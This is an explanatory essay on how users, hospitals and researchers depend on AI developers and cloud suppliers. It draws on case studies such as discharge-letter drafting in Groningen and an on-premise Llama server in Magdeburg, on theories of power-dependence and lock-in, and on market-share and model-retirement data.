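# Human dependence on the people who build AI systems, and how to measure it

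## What depending on the builders of AI means

People, firms and governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft letters, write computer code and answer questions, and few of them built the systems they use. A user depends on the builders of a system if losing it, or a change in its price or behaviour, would leave the user worse off in a way that matters, even after switching to the best available substitute. "Builders" covers the engineers and designers who make AI models and the companies that direct their work. Few companies develop leading systems, partly because of the expense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

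Depending on AI as a tool differs from depending on the people who make it. A translator who can no longer meet her deadlines without AI depends on the tool. But if five firms sell equally good tools at similar prices, and she can switch between them in an afternoon, no single firm has much power over her, although the five together still might.

### Models, weights and access

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A modern model's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules written by hand. The weights determine how strongly the small processing units inside the model act on one another. Developers set them by training, which means running the model on many examples while an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to reduce errors. According to Bengio and colleagues, this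 process starts with pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training follows, and it needs less computing power but far more human labour. It shapes much of what users notice about a model, such as its tone and what it refuses to do.

People usually use AI models through products that combine one or more models with other software. The chatbot ChatGPT, for example, uses OpenAI's models. One part of such a product is the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the product's maker places before each request and that users normally don't see. The maker can edit this prompt to change how the product behaves without changing the model's weights. Another part is the application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Through an API,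 a software firm can use another company's model in its own product without having a copy of the model.

A closed model is one that users can reach only through a service of this kind. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines it as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The procedure may include several models, and steps before and after them, so if the answers change, a customer cannot easily tell whether the weights, the prompt or some filter is responsible. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

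The difference between hosted and downloadable models matters most after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor usage, limit the number of requests, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all these powers over that copy. The paper treats this loss as a danger because it helps people who want to misuse a model. It also protects a hospital or ministry that fears losing a service, since the developer can't withdraw the copy. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that the adopter of an open-weight model gains control over version changes and takes on the work of deployment and maintenance.

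### One letter, from the ward to the developer

At the University Medical Centre Groningen in the Netherlands, software now drafts part of the discharge letter, which tells a patient's next doctor about the diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as tested in April 2025. The hospital keeps its patient records in software from the American company Epic. A tool in that software gathers the notes on one patient, adds instructions and sends everything to GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model that runs on Microsoft's cloud service Azure. GPT-4o returns a draft in Dutch, which the clinician must review and edit in routine use.

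The clinician can discard the draft and write the letter unaided, but cannot control how the tool writes the next draft. The hospital can switch the tool off, or change vendors when its contract with Epic ends, but otherwise has little control over the tool. Mehri and colleagues could not configure or replace the model, because Epic selects and maintains it, and they could not publish the prompt, because Epic owns the wording.

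Epic could therefore alter every letter in the hospital by editing one text. It could also move the tool to another developer's model, raise its price or drop it. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study at a large Dutch academic hospital, describes the same chain of Epic, Azure and OpenAI behind a tool that helps clinicians answer patients. Epic had also chosen the four categories into which that tool sorted incoming messages, each with its own prompt.

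Epic is in turn a customer of Microsoft, which sets its own terms. Under Microsoft's published policy, a finished model is available for 18 months from launch, after which requests to it return an error. Microsoft automatically moves customers on standard deployments to a successor, which it names only 90 to 120 days ahead. Customers can refuse the move, but their deployments then stop working on the retirement date. Microsoft grants no extensions and may retire a model at shorter notice because of a security or compliance problem.

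These dates are close enough to matter to a hospital. In mid-2026 Microsoft's retirement schedule listed 1 October 2026 as the end of GPT-4o on Azure, with GPT-5.1 as the replacement. GPT-4o had by then lasted more than two years, longer than Microsoft's policy promises, but GPT-5.5, which launched in April 2026, had an end date only a year away, which is shorter than the policy promises. The ratings that clinicians in Groningen gave in April 2025 apply to GPT-4o with one particular prompt, so a hospital has to test again to find out whether a successor leaves out or invents more.

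OpenAI, at the far end of the chain, decides which models to train, how they behave and on what terms others may use them. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this relationship, in which the developer sets a licence fee and a degree of openness, and a separate firm, the deployer (here, Epic), adapts the AI model for users. In this analysis, the developer chooses the fee and the openness together, aiming to keep the deployer from leaving for a rival, so a low initial price may be intended to retain the customer later.

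Some hospitals have fewer companies between the ward and the model. Microsoft sells Dragon Copilot, an assistant that drafts letters for clinicians in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and so fills the roles that Epic and Azure fill separately in Groningen. Alberta's public health service adapted an open-source AI scribe, which drafts a doctor's notes, and ran it on a cloud platform from the company Snowflake that it already used. *Berta* (2026) reports that commercial scribes cost between $99 and $600 per physician per month. The health service has since approved an expansion to 850 physicians, for whom commercial scribes would have cost roughly $1 million to $6 million a year. It no longer has to worry about a scribe vendor raising prices, but it still depends on a cloud company.

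### Supply, understanding and behaviour

Users may need three separate things from builders. The most obvious is continued supply. The service has to keep running at a price users can afford, and many users also count on builders to keep releasing better models.

Users may also depend on builders to explain how a system works, even when the builders only partly understand it. In Groningen, clinicians who did not know which letters came from the AI rated its drafts slightly less complete than the doctors' own, with median scores of 4.5 and 5 on a five-point scale. Explaining a particular omission might require the prompt, which Epic holds, and the weights and training data, which OpenAI holds. Even these may not be enough, since Bengio and colleagues observe that developers often find it hard to predict how and why their models acquire abilities or behave as they do.

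Builders also make decisions about how a model behaves. Epic's prompt instructs the model to prioritise clinically relevant information, leave out routine detail and avoid inferences that the notes do not support. Someone had to decide what counts as routine. A cardiologist and a family doctor might well disagree about that, but all 16 departments in the study used the same standard prompt.

A user can have one of these things without the others. A long contract may secure the supply of a model whose behaviour the customer cannot influence. A firm that writes its own system prompt has considerable influence over the model's behaviour, but may lose access to the model on a date someone else chooses. Downloaded weights secure the supply of one model and let outsiders examine it, but they come with no explanation of why the model gives the answers it does.

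### Engineers, companies, suppliers and states

The phrase "the people who control AI" tends to group several parties together. Individual engineers have the know-how. They choose training examples, decide which answers to reward and look for the cause when something goes wrong. Their employers need them because post-training takes so much skilled labour. But an engineer at OpenAI has no contract with a Dutch hospital and does not set the price or own the weights. If she resigns, the hospital still gets its letters, and her departure would matter to it only if her colleagues could not repair or improve the model without her.

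The company owns the weights, signs the contracts and can overrule its engineers. The price rises and withdrawals that users fear are usually the company's decisions.

AI models cannot run without cloud and chip suppliers, which may not build models themselves. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that models that look like alternatives may share one cloud provider or chip maker. In mid-2026, for example, Microsoft's Azure catalogue included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI. A customer that switched from one developer's model to another's on Azure would have protected itself against the first developer's decisions but not against Microsoft's.

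The state can bind all of these parties by law, and it may treat similar tools differently. Mehri and colleagues describe the Groningen tool as a documentation aid that falls outside the European rules on medical devices. EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* describes a tool for the same task, at the Chelsea and Westminster hospital trust in London, that is a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class. That tool runs on the NHS's own data platform, so the English state both hosts and regulates it. Marciniak argues that companies can also come to resemble governments, because they decide through their terms of service who may use a model, for what, and when an account faces suspension. His argument helps explain why people confuse the company with the state, but he bases it on a review of examples and does not measure how often such powers harm anyone.

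### Heavy use without dependence

Reliance is regular use of AI for a task, whether or not the user could manage without it. A hospital that drafts every discharge letter with AI relies on it heavily. How far it depends on the builders is determined by what would happen if they withdrew the tool. Part of the answer is known for Groningen, where Mehri and colleagues had eight clinicians compare 292 AI drafts with the letters doctors had written for the same patients. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both. Both reviewers trusted the doctor's letter in 95.5 per cent of cases and the AI's in 85.3 per cent. The best substitute for the tool, a doctor writing unaided, was at least as good, so the hospital would lose time rather than quality. The study did not measure how much time, but it may be considerable, given that only 300 of the 1,065 patients discharged that week had a finished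 doctor's letter. The loss could be greater if doctors fell out of practice or managers cut the hours once used for writing.

A hospital can also reduce its dependence while using AI as much as before, by running an open-weight model with its own staff. The university hospital in Magdeburg, Germany, has done so since March 2025. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a single on-site server with one Nvidia chip, which runs Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision 90B. The hospital's data team built the platform, and 322 employees registered to use it. Of the 91 who completed a survey, about six in ten used it at least once a week. The arrangement is less convenient than Groningen's. Some respondents asked for a link to the hospital's information system to help with physicians' reports, and about one in eight complained of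 false answers.

In exchange, Magdeburg has a copy of the Llama model that neither Meta nor Microsoft can change or reprice. Microsoft's schedule listed 13 June 2026 as the last day Azure would rent out the same model, with no replacement. A hospital renting it there would have had to find another host or another model, but Magdeburg's copy was not affected.

Grünig and colleagues calculate that the hospital pays about €150 per million tokens (word fragments), against €10 to €15 for the same amount of output from a public cloud service. They think institutions may accept the higher price in exchange for control of their data and independence from outside providers. The €150 figure is rough because it assumes two years of use at 12 hours per working day and leaves out maintenance and upgrades. It also reflects a slow output of 25 tokens a second.

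Magdeburg still depends on Nvidia for chips, on the few employees who know how the server works, and on somebody to make the next model. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out that a developer may stop releasing open weights, and that a user who lacks the training data and the recipe cannot rebuild the model from the start. Meta has already moved some way in that direction. Xu and colleagues note that it made Llama's weights widely available through 2025 and then, in 2026, introduced Muse Spark without downloadable weights. Magdeburg can keep the Llama model it has for as long as the hardware lasts, and it can look to other developers for a successor. Grünig and colleagues already mention DeepSeek as a candidate, which they expect would halve their cost per token.

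## How theorists define dependence and lock-in

The hospital in Magdeburg depends less on Meta than a customer who rents Llama does, because it can get the same answers another way. Sociologists, economists and philosophers defined this kind of dependence, mostly long before anyone sold access to an AI model. Their cases ranged from children's playmates to slavery, and their definitions require different measurements.

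### A stake and an alternative

The simplest definition comes from a sociology paper, *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962). According to it, one party's dependence on another rises with how much the first party cares about goals that the other can help or hinder, and falls as those goals become easier to reach elsewhere. An alternative that is hard to take up therefore reduces dependence only a little. Emerson's example is an employee with other job offers, who depends less on the current employer if taking one of them would involve little travel or trouble.

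He derives power from dependence. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

A home builder who badly wants capital and knows only one lender will accept terms that a builder with five lenders would refuse.

Power belongs to a relationship, so a researcher who asks how powerful OpenAI is must specify over whom. Power is also a potential, which shows only when one party demands something the other would rather refuse. Several years without a price rise are therefore weak evidence that a developer could not impose one. To measure dependence on AI developers, researchers have to estimate what customers would put up with, which is harder than recording what developers have done.

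Emerson gives no formula for combining the stake with the alternatives because he regards that as an empirical question. He leaves the choice of measures to each study. For the discharge letters in Groningen, the stake is high and the alternative is good but slow, so dependence is moderate. If the goal is an explanation that only a developer's engineers can give, there may be very few alternatives.

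Emerson's theory is also a reason to be careful with satisfaction surveys. People under pressure from a stronger party often adjust their values so that its demands hurt less, which he calls cost reduction. Clinicians who come to share Epic's view of what counts as routine detail will find the drafts less irritating, but the hospital will be just as exposed to the next change in the prompt.

Emerson reports two experiments in support of his theory. People conformed more to a group when they had more invested in it, and less when other groups accepted them. The experiments studied small groups of individuals, and he extends the theory to firms and nations by analogy.

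### Dependence between trading partners

The economist Albert Hirschman studied a similar imbalance between countries. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), he asked how Nazi Germany had gained political influence over smaller trading partners in south-eastern Europe. He distinguished two effects of trade on a country's power. The supply effect is the strength a country gains from the goods it imports. The influence effect is the power it gains from being able to stop trading with a partner that would struggle without the trade.

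The influence effect depends on how much the partner gains from the trade, and on how long and painful replacing it would be. Hirschman added that some people in the partner country build their livelihoods around the trade and will lobby to keep it. An AI company's customer may have such people too, such as a manager who has already cut the hours once spent writing letters.

Barry Eichengreen, in a column on interest.co.nz, connects Hirschman's supply effect with countries' current efforts to protect themselves by stockpiling rare earths, making more semiconductors at home and moving trade towards friendly countries. Downloaded model weights are a similar stockpile, except that using them does not deplete them.

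Hirschman also measured how concentrated a country's trade was among a few partners. He squared each partner's share, added the squares and took the square root. Orris Herfindahl used the sum of the squares, without taking the root, in a 1950 study of the American steel industry, and economists now call that version the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. When shares are expressed as percentages, the index ranges from near zero for a market with many tiny sellers to 10,000 for a monopoly.

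Suppose that four developers hold 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent of an invented market:

50² + 30² + 15² + 5² = 2,500 + 900 + 225 + 25 = 3,650

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same figure. Here that number is about 2.7, although the market has four suppliers. The 2023 US merger guidelines class any market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

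Now suppose that the two largest developers run their models on the same cloud, while the others each use a different one. For a customer worried about a cloud failure, the two largest count as a single supplier with 80 per cent:

80² + 15² + 5² = 6,400 + 225 + 25 = 6,650

That is equivalent to having about 1.5 suppliers of equal size. No developer's market share has changed, but one failure could now stop four-fifths of the market's AI use instead of half. If all four developers also needed chips from the same maker, the index for chips would be 10,000. Researchers therefore have to calculate the index separately for models, clouds and chips, and say which one each figure describes.

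The index also has to be calculated for the party whose exposure is being measured. Competition authorities apply it to sellers' shares of a market, whereas Hirschman applied it to one country's trade. A firm that buys all its AI from the developer with 5 per cent of the market described above has an index of 10,000 for its own purchases, although the market's index is 3,650.

Neither version accounts for substitutes. Groningen has a single chain of suppliers but a good substitute. A firm that divides its work equally among four specialised models has an index of only 2,500, but if none of the four can do another's job, losing any one of them may cause serious problems. Some researchers combine concentration with other measures in a composite index, which requires deciding how much each measure should count.

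### Losses before and after adjustment

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye added substitutes and time to the definition. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), they distinguished sensitivity, the harm a country suffers from an outside change before it has altered its policies, from vulnerability, the harm it still suffers after altering them. Two countries that each import 35 per cent of their oil may be equally sensitive to a price rise. But if the first can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the second has no such sources, the second is far more vulnerable.

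An afternoon-long outage of an AI service shows its users' sensitivity. It shows their vulnerability only if it lasts long enough for them to try alternatives. The loss from a withdrawal of the service includes both, and a calculation with invented figures shows how they combine.

A firm does £10m of AI-aided work a year, or about £192,000 a week, and its supplier withdraws without notice. Switching to a substitute takes four weeks, during which the firm loses 40 per cent of the value of this work and staff do the rest by hand. The substitute is 10 per cent worse than the original for the other 48 weeks of the year.

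During the switch: £10m × 4/52 × 0.40 = £0.31m

After the switch: £10m × 48/52 × 0.10 = £0.92m

The annual loss is £1.23m, or about 12 per cent of the value of the year's AI-aided work. The weekly loss is about £77,000 during the switch and £19,000 after it, but three-quarters of the annual loss comes after the switch because the small shortfall in quality lasts much longer. A study of only the first month would therefore miss most of the loss.

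The result changes a great deal with the substitute:

| What the firm can turn to | First 4 weeks | Next 48 weeks | Year's loss | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A substitute as good as the original | £0.31m | £0 | £0.31m | 3% |
| A substitute 10 per cent worse | £0.31m | £0.92m | £1.23m | 12% |
| No other AI, only unaided staff | £0.31m | £3.69m | £4.00m | 40% |
| No substitute of any kind | £0.77m | £9.23m | £10.00m | 100% |

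If the firm cannot switch to another AI, its loss stays at 40 per cent all year. If its staff cannot do the work either, the loss rises to 100 per cent. In every row, the firm relies on AI for the same £10m of work a year.

If the firm hears early enough to finish switching before the cut-off, it avoids the four bad weeks but has an inferior tool for the whole year, so notice only reduces its loss from £1.23m to £1m. Notice would help much more for a firm that needed six months to switch.

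The calculation also gives a monetary measure of power in Emerson's sense. A firm that looks one year ahead would rather meet any demand costing less than £1.23m than lose its supplier overnight. A price rise announced in advance gives the supplier slightly less leverage, because the firm can prepare to leave while it is still paying.

These figures leave out the cost of retraining staff and rewriting software, and they count only the firm's own loss. A 40 per cent shortfall in £10m of work is a commercial nuisance if the work is advertising copy, but patients could die if it is triage in an emergency department. Criticality, the harm that follows when a task stops, therefore needs its own measure.

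### Switching costs and increasing returns

In the calculation above, the firm's cost of switching is fixed, but economists have also studied where such costs come from and what sellers do about them. Paul Klemperer showed in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987) that two products may be identical before a purchase and very different afterwards, because the buyer has learned to use one of them or built other equipment around it. The seller can then charge that buyer more than a rival would, by as much as the cost of switching.

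Sellers who expect this will compete hard for new customers, perhaps at a loss. Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro described this pattern in 1988, and Burnat and Davidson (2026) summarise it as "invest then harvest" in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. An AI service may therefore be cheap because its developer has little power over customers or because it is still acquiring them. A researcher could tell these apart by comparing the prices that new and established customers pay over several years.

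Farrell and Shapiro also found that a firm with many existing customers may keep its price high for them and let a rival take the newcomers. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, then falls each year even though the older customers remain as locked in as before.

For AI, know-how is an important part of the switching cost. In the mathematical model of developers and deployers described earlier, Xu and colleagues assume that a deployer gets better at adapting one developer's AI model by running an application on it. Its staff learn where the AI model fails and which instructions work, and some of this knowledge is useless with another one. The developer's best strategy depends on how strong this learning effect is.

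When learning is weak, the developer expects to lose the deployer to a rival, so it charges a high fee while it can. It is also fully open about its model, since openness increases current use. When learning is stronger, keeping the deployer becomes worthwhile, and the developer restricts openness to make the rival's model harder to adopt. When learning is very strong, the developer cuts its fee to encourage use and can be more open again, because the deployer's accumulated experience keeps it from switching.

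In this analysis, neither a low fee nor a fairly open model is good evidence that a customer is free to leave. Xu and colleagues advise deployers to assess how much of their expertise would carry over to another model, because developers find it harder to retain deployers whose experience is transferable. Their results follow from assumptions about two periods and two developers, and they do not estimate how much deployers learn from experience in practice.

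Lock-in can also affect quality and safety. Burnat and Davidson model a vendor that chooses how much to reduce the harm its AI system may cause, and a customer that chooses how closely to monitor the system after adopting it. Evidence of harm is useful to the customer only if it can then get compensation or leave. They represent this recourse as

effective recourse = δ / (1 + s)

where δ is the recourse available without lock-in and s is the switching cost. At a switching cost of 9, the customer has a tenth of its original recourse, and at 1 it has half. As recourse shrinks, the customer monitors less, the vendor faces less risk of a penalty, and it spends less on preventing harm.

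In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. It falls to 0.37 with a switching cost of 9 and to 0.27 with a switching cost of 1. Adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real vendor. Burnat and Davidson also find that weak outside checks can leave customers poorly protected even where switching is fairly easy, and that strong enough audit rights work however locked in the customer is. A researcher testing their account would have to record how much customers check a system as well as how much they pay for it.

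Klemperer described how individual customers get stuck after buying, while W. Brian Arthur described how a whole market can get stuck even if nobody ever switches. In Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), people arrive in random order and each chooses one of two technologies. Some prefer technology A and others B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns to adoption.

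Suppose technologies A and B compete for users, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to its value. Newcomers who prefer B value its features at 10 points more than A's. While A and B have similar numbers of adopters, each newcomer chooses the one whose features they prefer. Once A is more than 10 adopters ahead, even newcomers who prefer B's features do better by choosing A, so everyone chooses A and its lead can only grow. Which technology wins depends on who happened to arrive early, and the losing one might have served people better in the long run.

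AI models could attract users in this way if other firms build their tools around the most popular one, or if its developer uses customers' feedback to improve it. A researcher would test whether a model becomes more useful to newcomers as its number of users grows, with its technical quality held constant. A large market share is not enough to show this effect, since people may be choosing the best model. David Collingridge argued more broadly that technologies become hard for societies to change once they are established.

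### Exit costs and domination

Philosophers have used dependence to explain what is wrong with certain kinds of power. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, Lovett defines people as dominated to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else wields arbitrary power over them. He judges how dependent they are by their exit costs, the costs of leaving the relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains his reasoning with the example of a worker who can easily get another job just as good. That worker has low exit costs, and so probably depends on the employer too little to be dominated.

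Exit cost and vulnerability are closely related, and the £1.23m above could measure either. Lovett also asks whether anything restrains the stronger party. In his 2010 book, he calls power arbitrary unless effective rules known to everyone concerned reliably constrain it. Philip Pettit, the other main theorist in this tradition, also requires that the people subject to a power have some control over it.

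Microsoft's retirement policy illustrates the difference. Customers can plan around it, but Microsoft wrote it and can depart from it. On Lovett's account, the policy would reduce domination if an outside body reliably held Microsoft to it. Pettit would also want customers to have a say in its terms. A researcher who follows either theorist must estimate the cost of leaving, and must also read contracts and regulations and find out who enforces them.

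### A benevolent supplier

A customer can depend on a well-meaning supplier. Emerson defines dependence only by the customer's stake and alternatives, and the firm in the calculation loses £1.23m whatever the supplier's motive for withdrawing. Good intentions may make withdrawal less likely. If the chance is 1 per cent a year, the expected annual loss is about £12,300, but an actual withdrawal would still cost the firm £1.23m.

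Philosophers disagree about whether such a supplier dominates its customers. Pettit says it does if it could interfere with their choices at will. His example is a slave with a kind owner, who is still unfree because the kindness could end at any time. For the same reason, Pettit and Lovett have held that the powerful cannot reduce domination by restraining themselves.

Marilyn Friedman objects that Pettit's approach makes domination far too common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her example of caregivers, who could easily harm the people they look after but would never consider it. She would count only actual or attempted interference as domination. Ian Shapiro describes a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child but is known to attack only black children. It seems odd to say that he dominates the white children equally. Defenders of Pettit's approach can reply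 that laws against abuse penalize caregivers who do harm, and that such penalties are the kind of outside check that reduces domination.

Pettit's argument is the stronger one for measuring dependence on AI companies. A company's managers, owners and finances can change during a contract, so its present goodwill is poor evidence of how it will behave later. But Friedman and Shapiro are right that being able to do harm differs from having done it. A study should report separately how much customers could lose, what outside checks exist and what the supplier has done.

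### A competitive market

Competition should end dependence on any one supplier. *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013) quotes Pettit approving of Adam Smith's belief that markets can reduce dependency and domination. It also gives Gerald Gaus's objection that if the mere potential to interfere is enough to count as domination, theorists like Pettit must oppose market competition and the inequalities it produces. Pettit can answer that potential interference matters little when the customer can switch to an equally good seller.

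That answer considers each seller separately. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* argues that capitalists dominate workers even when workers can easily leave particular firms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nineteenth-century labour reformers made the related point that a worker without land or tools may choose among employers but has to choose one of them. Others, following Karl Marx, say that the market itself dominates everyone in it, since any producer who does not maximise profit will lose out to those who do.

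The translator who could switch between five equally good AI tools is in a similar position. If all five firms cut her off, she would have to work unaided and would lose 40 per cent of the work, as the table above shows. She might go out of business if her rivals kept their AI. A calculation can detect this dependence only if it removes all the developers at once.

A separate question is whether the five together have power over her. Keith Dowding has pointed out that some group of people could always gang up on anyone, so if the mere possibility counts, everybody dominates everybody else. In his later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett holds that a group can dominate someone only if its members have already solved the problem of acting together or are about to. Five developers that compete on price are probably not such a group, though they would come closer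 if they fixed prices or adopted a common policy on whom to serve. A cloud company that all five use could cut them off without any agreement among them, and a government could do so by law.

### When the supplier needs its customers

Emerson argues that when two parties, A and B, depend on each other equally, neither has an advantage, but each can still make the other do things it would otherwise resist. By this reasoning, developers' need for customers to pay for chips and staff does not cancel the developers' power over those customers. Emerson defines A's power advantage as A's power over B minus B's power over A, so an advantage of zero may describe two casual acquaintances or two parties that could ruin each other.

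A developer and an ordinary customer rarely depend on each other equally. Suppose the firm in the earlier calculation pays £1m a year to a developer with annual sales of £5bn. If they part, the developer loses 0.02 per cent of its sales, while the firm loses 12 per cent of its AI-aided work. Emerson explains how such an imbalance can arise without anybody planning it. In his example, two children who have only each other to play with take turns. When one of them meets a third child, the other's position weakens, and the child with two playmates gradually comes to dominate. Similarly, each new customer makes a developer slightly less dependent on its existing ones.

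Customers can respond in any of the four ways that Emerson says can make an unequal relationship more balanced. The weaker party can want the goal less, as when a hospital decides that some letters do not need AI. It can find other ways to reach the goal. It can give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, perhaps by becoming a prestigious reference customer. The weaker parties can also combine, so that the stronger one has nowhere else to go. A thousand firms paying £1m each would account for a fifth of the developer's sales, so the developer would take a joint threat to leave seriously, though it might ignore a thousand separate complaints.

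Some philosophers have come to accept a view of equal power like Emerson's. Andreas Schmidt gives the example of two equally matched gunslingers, either of whom could kill the other, and argues that they dominate each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett responded by dropping his requirement that domination involve unequal power. Callum Zavos MacRae replies that each gunslinger is at the mercy of the other's will, but that domination means unequal status, and the gunslingers' status is equal. The two sides disagree about the word "domination", but both accept that each gunslinger is in danger. A study of AI supply should likewise report the customer's potential loss and the developer's separately, because subtracting one from the other would hide a relationship in which both were large.

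Hirschman later came to think that he had made the weaker party look too helpless. In his 1978 article *Beyond asymmetry*, he argues that a small country that depends on a large one thinks about the relationship a great deal, while the large one is busy with more important partners. The small country may therefore work harder to escape than the large one works to prevent it. The Strategist's *Power and interdependence in the Trump era* makes a similar point about American economic pressure. Other countries may be unable to leave US networks quickly, but when the US uses those networks as leverage, it gives them a stronger reason to leave in the long run.

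The same could happen to an AI developer that exploited its customers. But it would take time, and meanwhile those customers would be accumulating the model-specific experience that Xu and colleagues describe, which raises their switching costs. Only records of actual use can show whether customers find or build alternatives faster than those costs grow.

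## What market and usage records show

Most companies don't disclose which AI models they use, but researchers who run experiments on a model normally name it in their papers. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) uses those names to measure how much one field relies on a few developers, and how many of its experiments nobody can now repeat. Records of business use are patchier, and some of the most widely quoted come from investors in AI developers.

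### The models behind 74,029 papers

Dong and colleagues took every readable paper from 2018 to June 2026 in the ACL Anthology, an open archive of research on language and computing. They gave each paper's text, without the reference list, to Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, and told it to list the models that the paper's authors had run themselves. Each entry had to include a quotation containing the model's name. The researchers then merged different spellings of the same name and used fixed rules to sort the names into closed models, open-weight models and older language models such as BERT. A paper counts once towards each type, however many models of that type its authors ran.

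They checked the results by comparing 425 entries from 100 papers with the papers themselves, and found an average accuracy of 94.6 per cent. This check catches made-up or incorrect entries, but not models missing from Gemma's output. They also repeated the whole extraction with a second model, Alibaba's Qwen, and the two lists agreed 96.7 per cent of the time. Both extractions might have the same omissions, but errors of a few per cent would not change the main findings.

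Of the 42,019 papers published since the start of 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, 47.8 per cent used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. About 500 earlier papers also did, which brings the total to 20,575. OpenAI's models appear in 95 per cent of these papers, Google's in 23 per cent and Anthropic's in 16 per cent.

Dong and colleagues looked up the three companies' published retirement dates. By 24 June 2026, 71.6 per cent of the 20,575 papers had used at least one version that its developer had since deprecated, meaning marked for retirement, and 34.3 per cent had used at least one that had already been shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used from these companies had been shut down, so nobody can repeat that part of the work through an official service. The number of papers that used a deprecated model nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026.

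The researchers call these figures lower bounds, because many authors write only "ChatGPT", which matches no dated version. However, one assumption could inflate the figures. Only 14 per cent of closed-model mentions give an exact version. Where authors wrote just "GPT-4", Dong and colleagues used the whole family's retirement date, since developers usually retire a family together. Some papers may therefore count as affected even though the version they used still runs.

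The same papers contain evidence of alternatives. Since 2023, 53.6 per cent have used at least one open-weight model, most often Meta's Llama. The yearly figures for the three main conferences suggest that researchers mostly added open-weight models to closed ones and did not replace them:

| Year | Used a closed model | Used an open-weight model | Used both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33% | 23% | 0% |
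| 2024 | 62% | 67% | 29% |
| 2025 | 65% | 82% | 47% |
| 2026, to June | 65% | 88% | 53% |

The last column follows from the other two. If 65 per cent of papers used a closed model and 88 per cent used an open-weight one, at least 53 per cent must have used both.

The concentration on a few developers doesn't show that researchers have no adequate substitute, although Dong and colleagues take it as a sign of that. OpenAI could appear in 95 per cent of closed-model papers because no other model would work, or because researchers liked GPT-4 and expected reviewers to ask for it. A paper that tests GPT-4 for cultural bias has to use GPT-4, but one that used it to label ten thousand sentences could probably have used Llama. The audit did not record what each paper used the model for, so it measures reliance much better than dependence. It does establish that other researchers can no longer rerun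 some published experiments.

### Where the 88 per cent comes from

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold 88 per cent of the business market for AI models, according to a widely quoted estimate in an annual report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which the report ranks first.

Menlo and a research firm asked 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies to estimate what share of their AI work ran on each model. Tully and colleagues gave more weight to larger applications, compared the results with published finances where they could, and presented them as shares of spending. The 88 per cent is therefore an estimate of spending based largely on respondents' reports of use. Menlo's count of the whole market also leaves out models served through clouds such as Azure, and AI features inside existing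 software. An American hospital's use of a tool like Groningen's, which is a feature of Epic's software and runs on Azure, would be left out for both reasons.

By November 2026 the three companies' combined share of this spending had reached 95 per cent, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). Menlo's figures give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,800 for 2025 and 4,100 for 2026, equivalent to a fall from about three and a half equal-sized suppliers to about two and a half.

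*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) puts OpenAI first with about 56 per cent of spending, roughly double Menlo's figure for it two months earlier. Wang, Kahl and Xu work for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, so each firm put a company it part-owned in first place.

Differences in method could explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues surveyed 100 executives at very large companies in several parts of the world and excluded start-ups that sell AI coding tools. Coding is Anthropic's strongest market, and Tully and colleagues credit the company with 54 per cent of it. Wang and colleagues also say that they did not sample at random and may have over-represented companies advanced in AI.

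Payment records don't depend on managers' memories. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, publishes the share of its customers that pay each AI developer. Ramp benefits when companies worry about their AI bills, but its index is at least based on real transactions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*, most of the companies are American, and the index shows which of them pay but not how much. A firm with one subscription therefore counts the same as a firm that spends millions.

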